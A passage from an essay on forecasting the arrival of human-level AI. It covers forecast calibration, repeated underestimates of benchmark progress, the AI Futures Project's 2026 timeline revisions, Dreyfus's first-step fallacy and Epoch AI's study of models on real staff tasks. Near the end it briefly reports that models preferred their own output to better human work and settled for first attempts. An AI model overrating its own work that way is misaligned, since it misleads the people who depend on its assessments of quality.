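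It also applies only to the probability of a fixed claim, such as human-level AI by 2035. A forecaster's predicted date can keep moving later without her having made a mistake. If she always gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in the next year, provided it hasn't already, her even-odds date will always be about fourteen years ahead. Each year that passes without it moves that date back a year, but she had given that outcome a 95% chance.

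A long run of surprises in the same direction is a different matter, provided the surprises are separate and the forecaster had time to learn between them. Recent AI forecasts come close to meeting these conditions. Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and himself over the 18 months to October 2026, and found that nearly all had underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, which was bolder than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

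Todd's explanation shows how one mistake can produce many misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable if both seemed equally likely, but it meant he would be wrong in the same direction on nearly every question, whichever trend held. So his 2025 misses should count as one or two surprises, however many tests he forecast.

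By the spring of 2026 forecasters had seen the results from both 2022 and 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a new panel's predictions for METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability. The best figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all predicted between three and four hours by the end of the year. Todd says the horizon reached three hours in April, and thinks it is on track to reach about six by December. So the typical forecast still seems to have been too low after at least two rounds of correction.

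The superforecasters had learned something, though. In 2022 they had been more doubtful than the experts, but they now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that level of reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

Todd found that the heads of AI companies, unlike those who expected progress to be slower than it was, were somewhat too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Someone who heavily discounted the promises because the companies were raising money would have been less accurate than someone who added a year.

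A person who finds human-level AI implausible can apply the same check to herself. If she remembers being surprised by what AI could do in 2023, and again in 2025 and 2026, she has been underestimating it, and she should revise her sense of what is plausible by more than the latest surprise alone would justify. Caplan did this after a single exam. If she hasn't been surprised, she either expected these advances or stopped following them.

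### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for others to check them for bias in one direction. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term marks the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", alludes to earlier revisions towards later dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

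Less than three months later they changed their minds. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given even odds that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would exist before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues moved that date to 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which would be human-level AI on almost any definition. Their main reason was METR's estimate for Anthropic, which they calculated implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

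The forecasting group Sentinel also brought forward its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. If Sentinel was reacting to the same METR report, its revision is little additional evidence, because revisions based on the same report are not independent.

An event with a 4% chance happens one time in 25, so this jump doesn't prove that the AI Futures Project had been reasoning badly. The group had also made the opposite error earlier, when its scenario *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Forecasters without a strong bias should err in both directions, as the group did. All three of its revisions in 2026 brought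 the dates forward, but one was tiny, and three revisions are little evidence of a bias. In hindsight, the extra confidence the group reported in August looks worse than its dates do.

A better reason for caution about the new forecast is that Lifland and colleagues wrote it quickly, admit that it may contain errors, and had reached no firm conclusion about why their model failed. With their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, they estimate that the new kind of researcher will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Extending trends worked well in the tournament, so this is a reasonable way to forecast, but the estimates rely on overlapping data and are therefore not independent of each other.

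A doubter would be partly right to say that experts whose forecasts can move by a year or more in three months don't know what they are talking about. Kahneman and Klein would agree that nobody has a trained intuition for when human-level AI will arrive. But the doubter can't use the experts' ignorance to support her own low probability. If nobody can forecast its arrival well, a confident "not for a century" is as hard to justify as a confident "next year".

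### First steps and test scores

In 1965 Dreyfus described a cycle in which AI researchers had an early success, made grand claims and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He later attacked the reasoning behind such claims as the *first-step fallacy*, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that because a program has taken a first step towards intelligence, more steps of the same kind will reach it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

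This is a fair warning to anyone who has just been surprised by AI progress. A forecaster who underestimated how soon AI would win an Olympiad gold medal has learned that AI is better at competition mathematics than she thought. She has learned something about human-level AI only if such a result is more likely when human-level AI is near than when it is far off. The monkey's climb is no evidence about moon landings, because monkeys would climb trees whether or not a landing was near. The theorem-proving programs of the 1950s were slightly better evidence, but much weaker than Simon supposed, because a machine could do logic without being able to follow a children's story.

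Dreyfus's warning has lost some of its force since then. He was criticising people who extrapolated from one or two narrow programs. By 2026 a single model could hold a conversation, write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and progress across such different abilities is harder to dismiss. Still, we can't tell from past progress how much remains to be done, and the last few abilities may need an idea that nobody has had.

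Test scores can also overstate how well models do useful work. In Epoch AI's November study of its own staff's work, no model reached an employee's standard, though two of Anthropic's models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, yet Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points behind Fable. The gap suggests that the benchmarks miss some of what the work requires. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to notice and correct their other faults.

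Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and models could improve at them as quickly as they did at mathematics. For now, the tasks show that a doubter can accept every surprising test result and still have reason to think something is missing.

People who disagree about human-level AI often expect similar test results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the 2025 results about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups differ mainly over what will happen once the scores are high. Doubters have been better at predicting those effects than at predicting progress in mathematics. Todd and most other forecasters predicted no large effect on economic output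 or employment by late 2026, and so far there hasn't been one.
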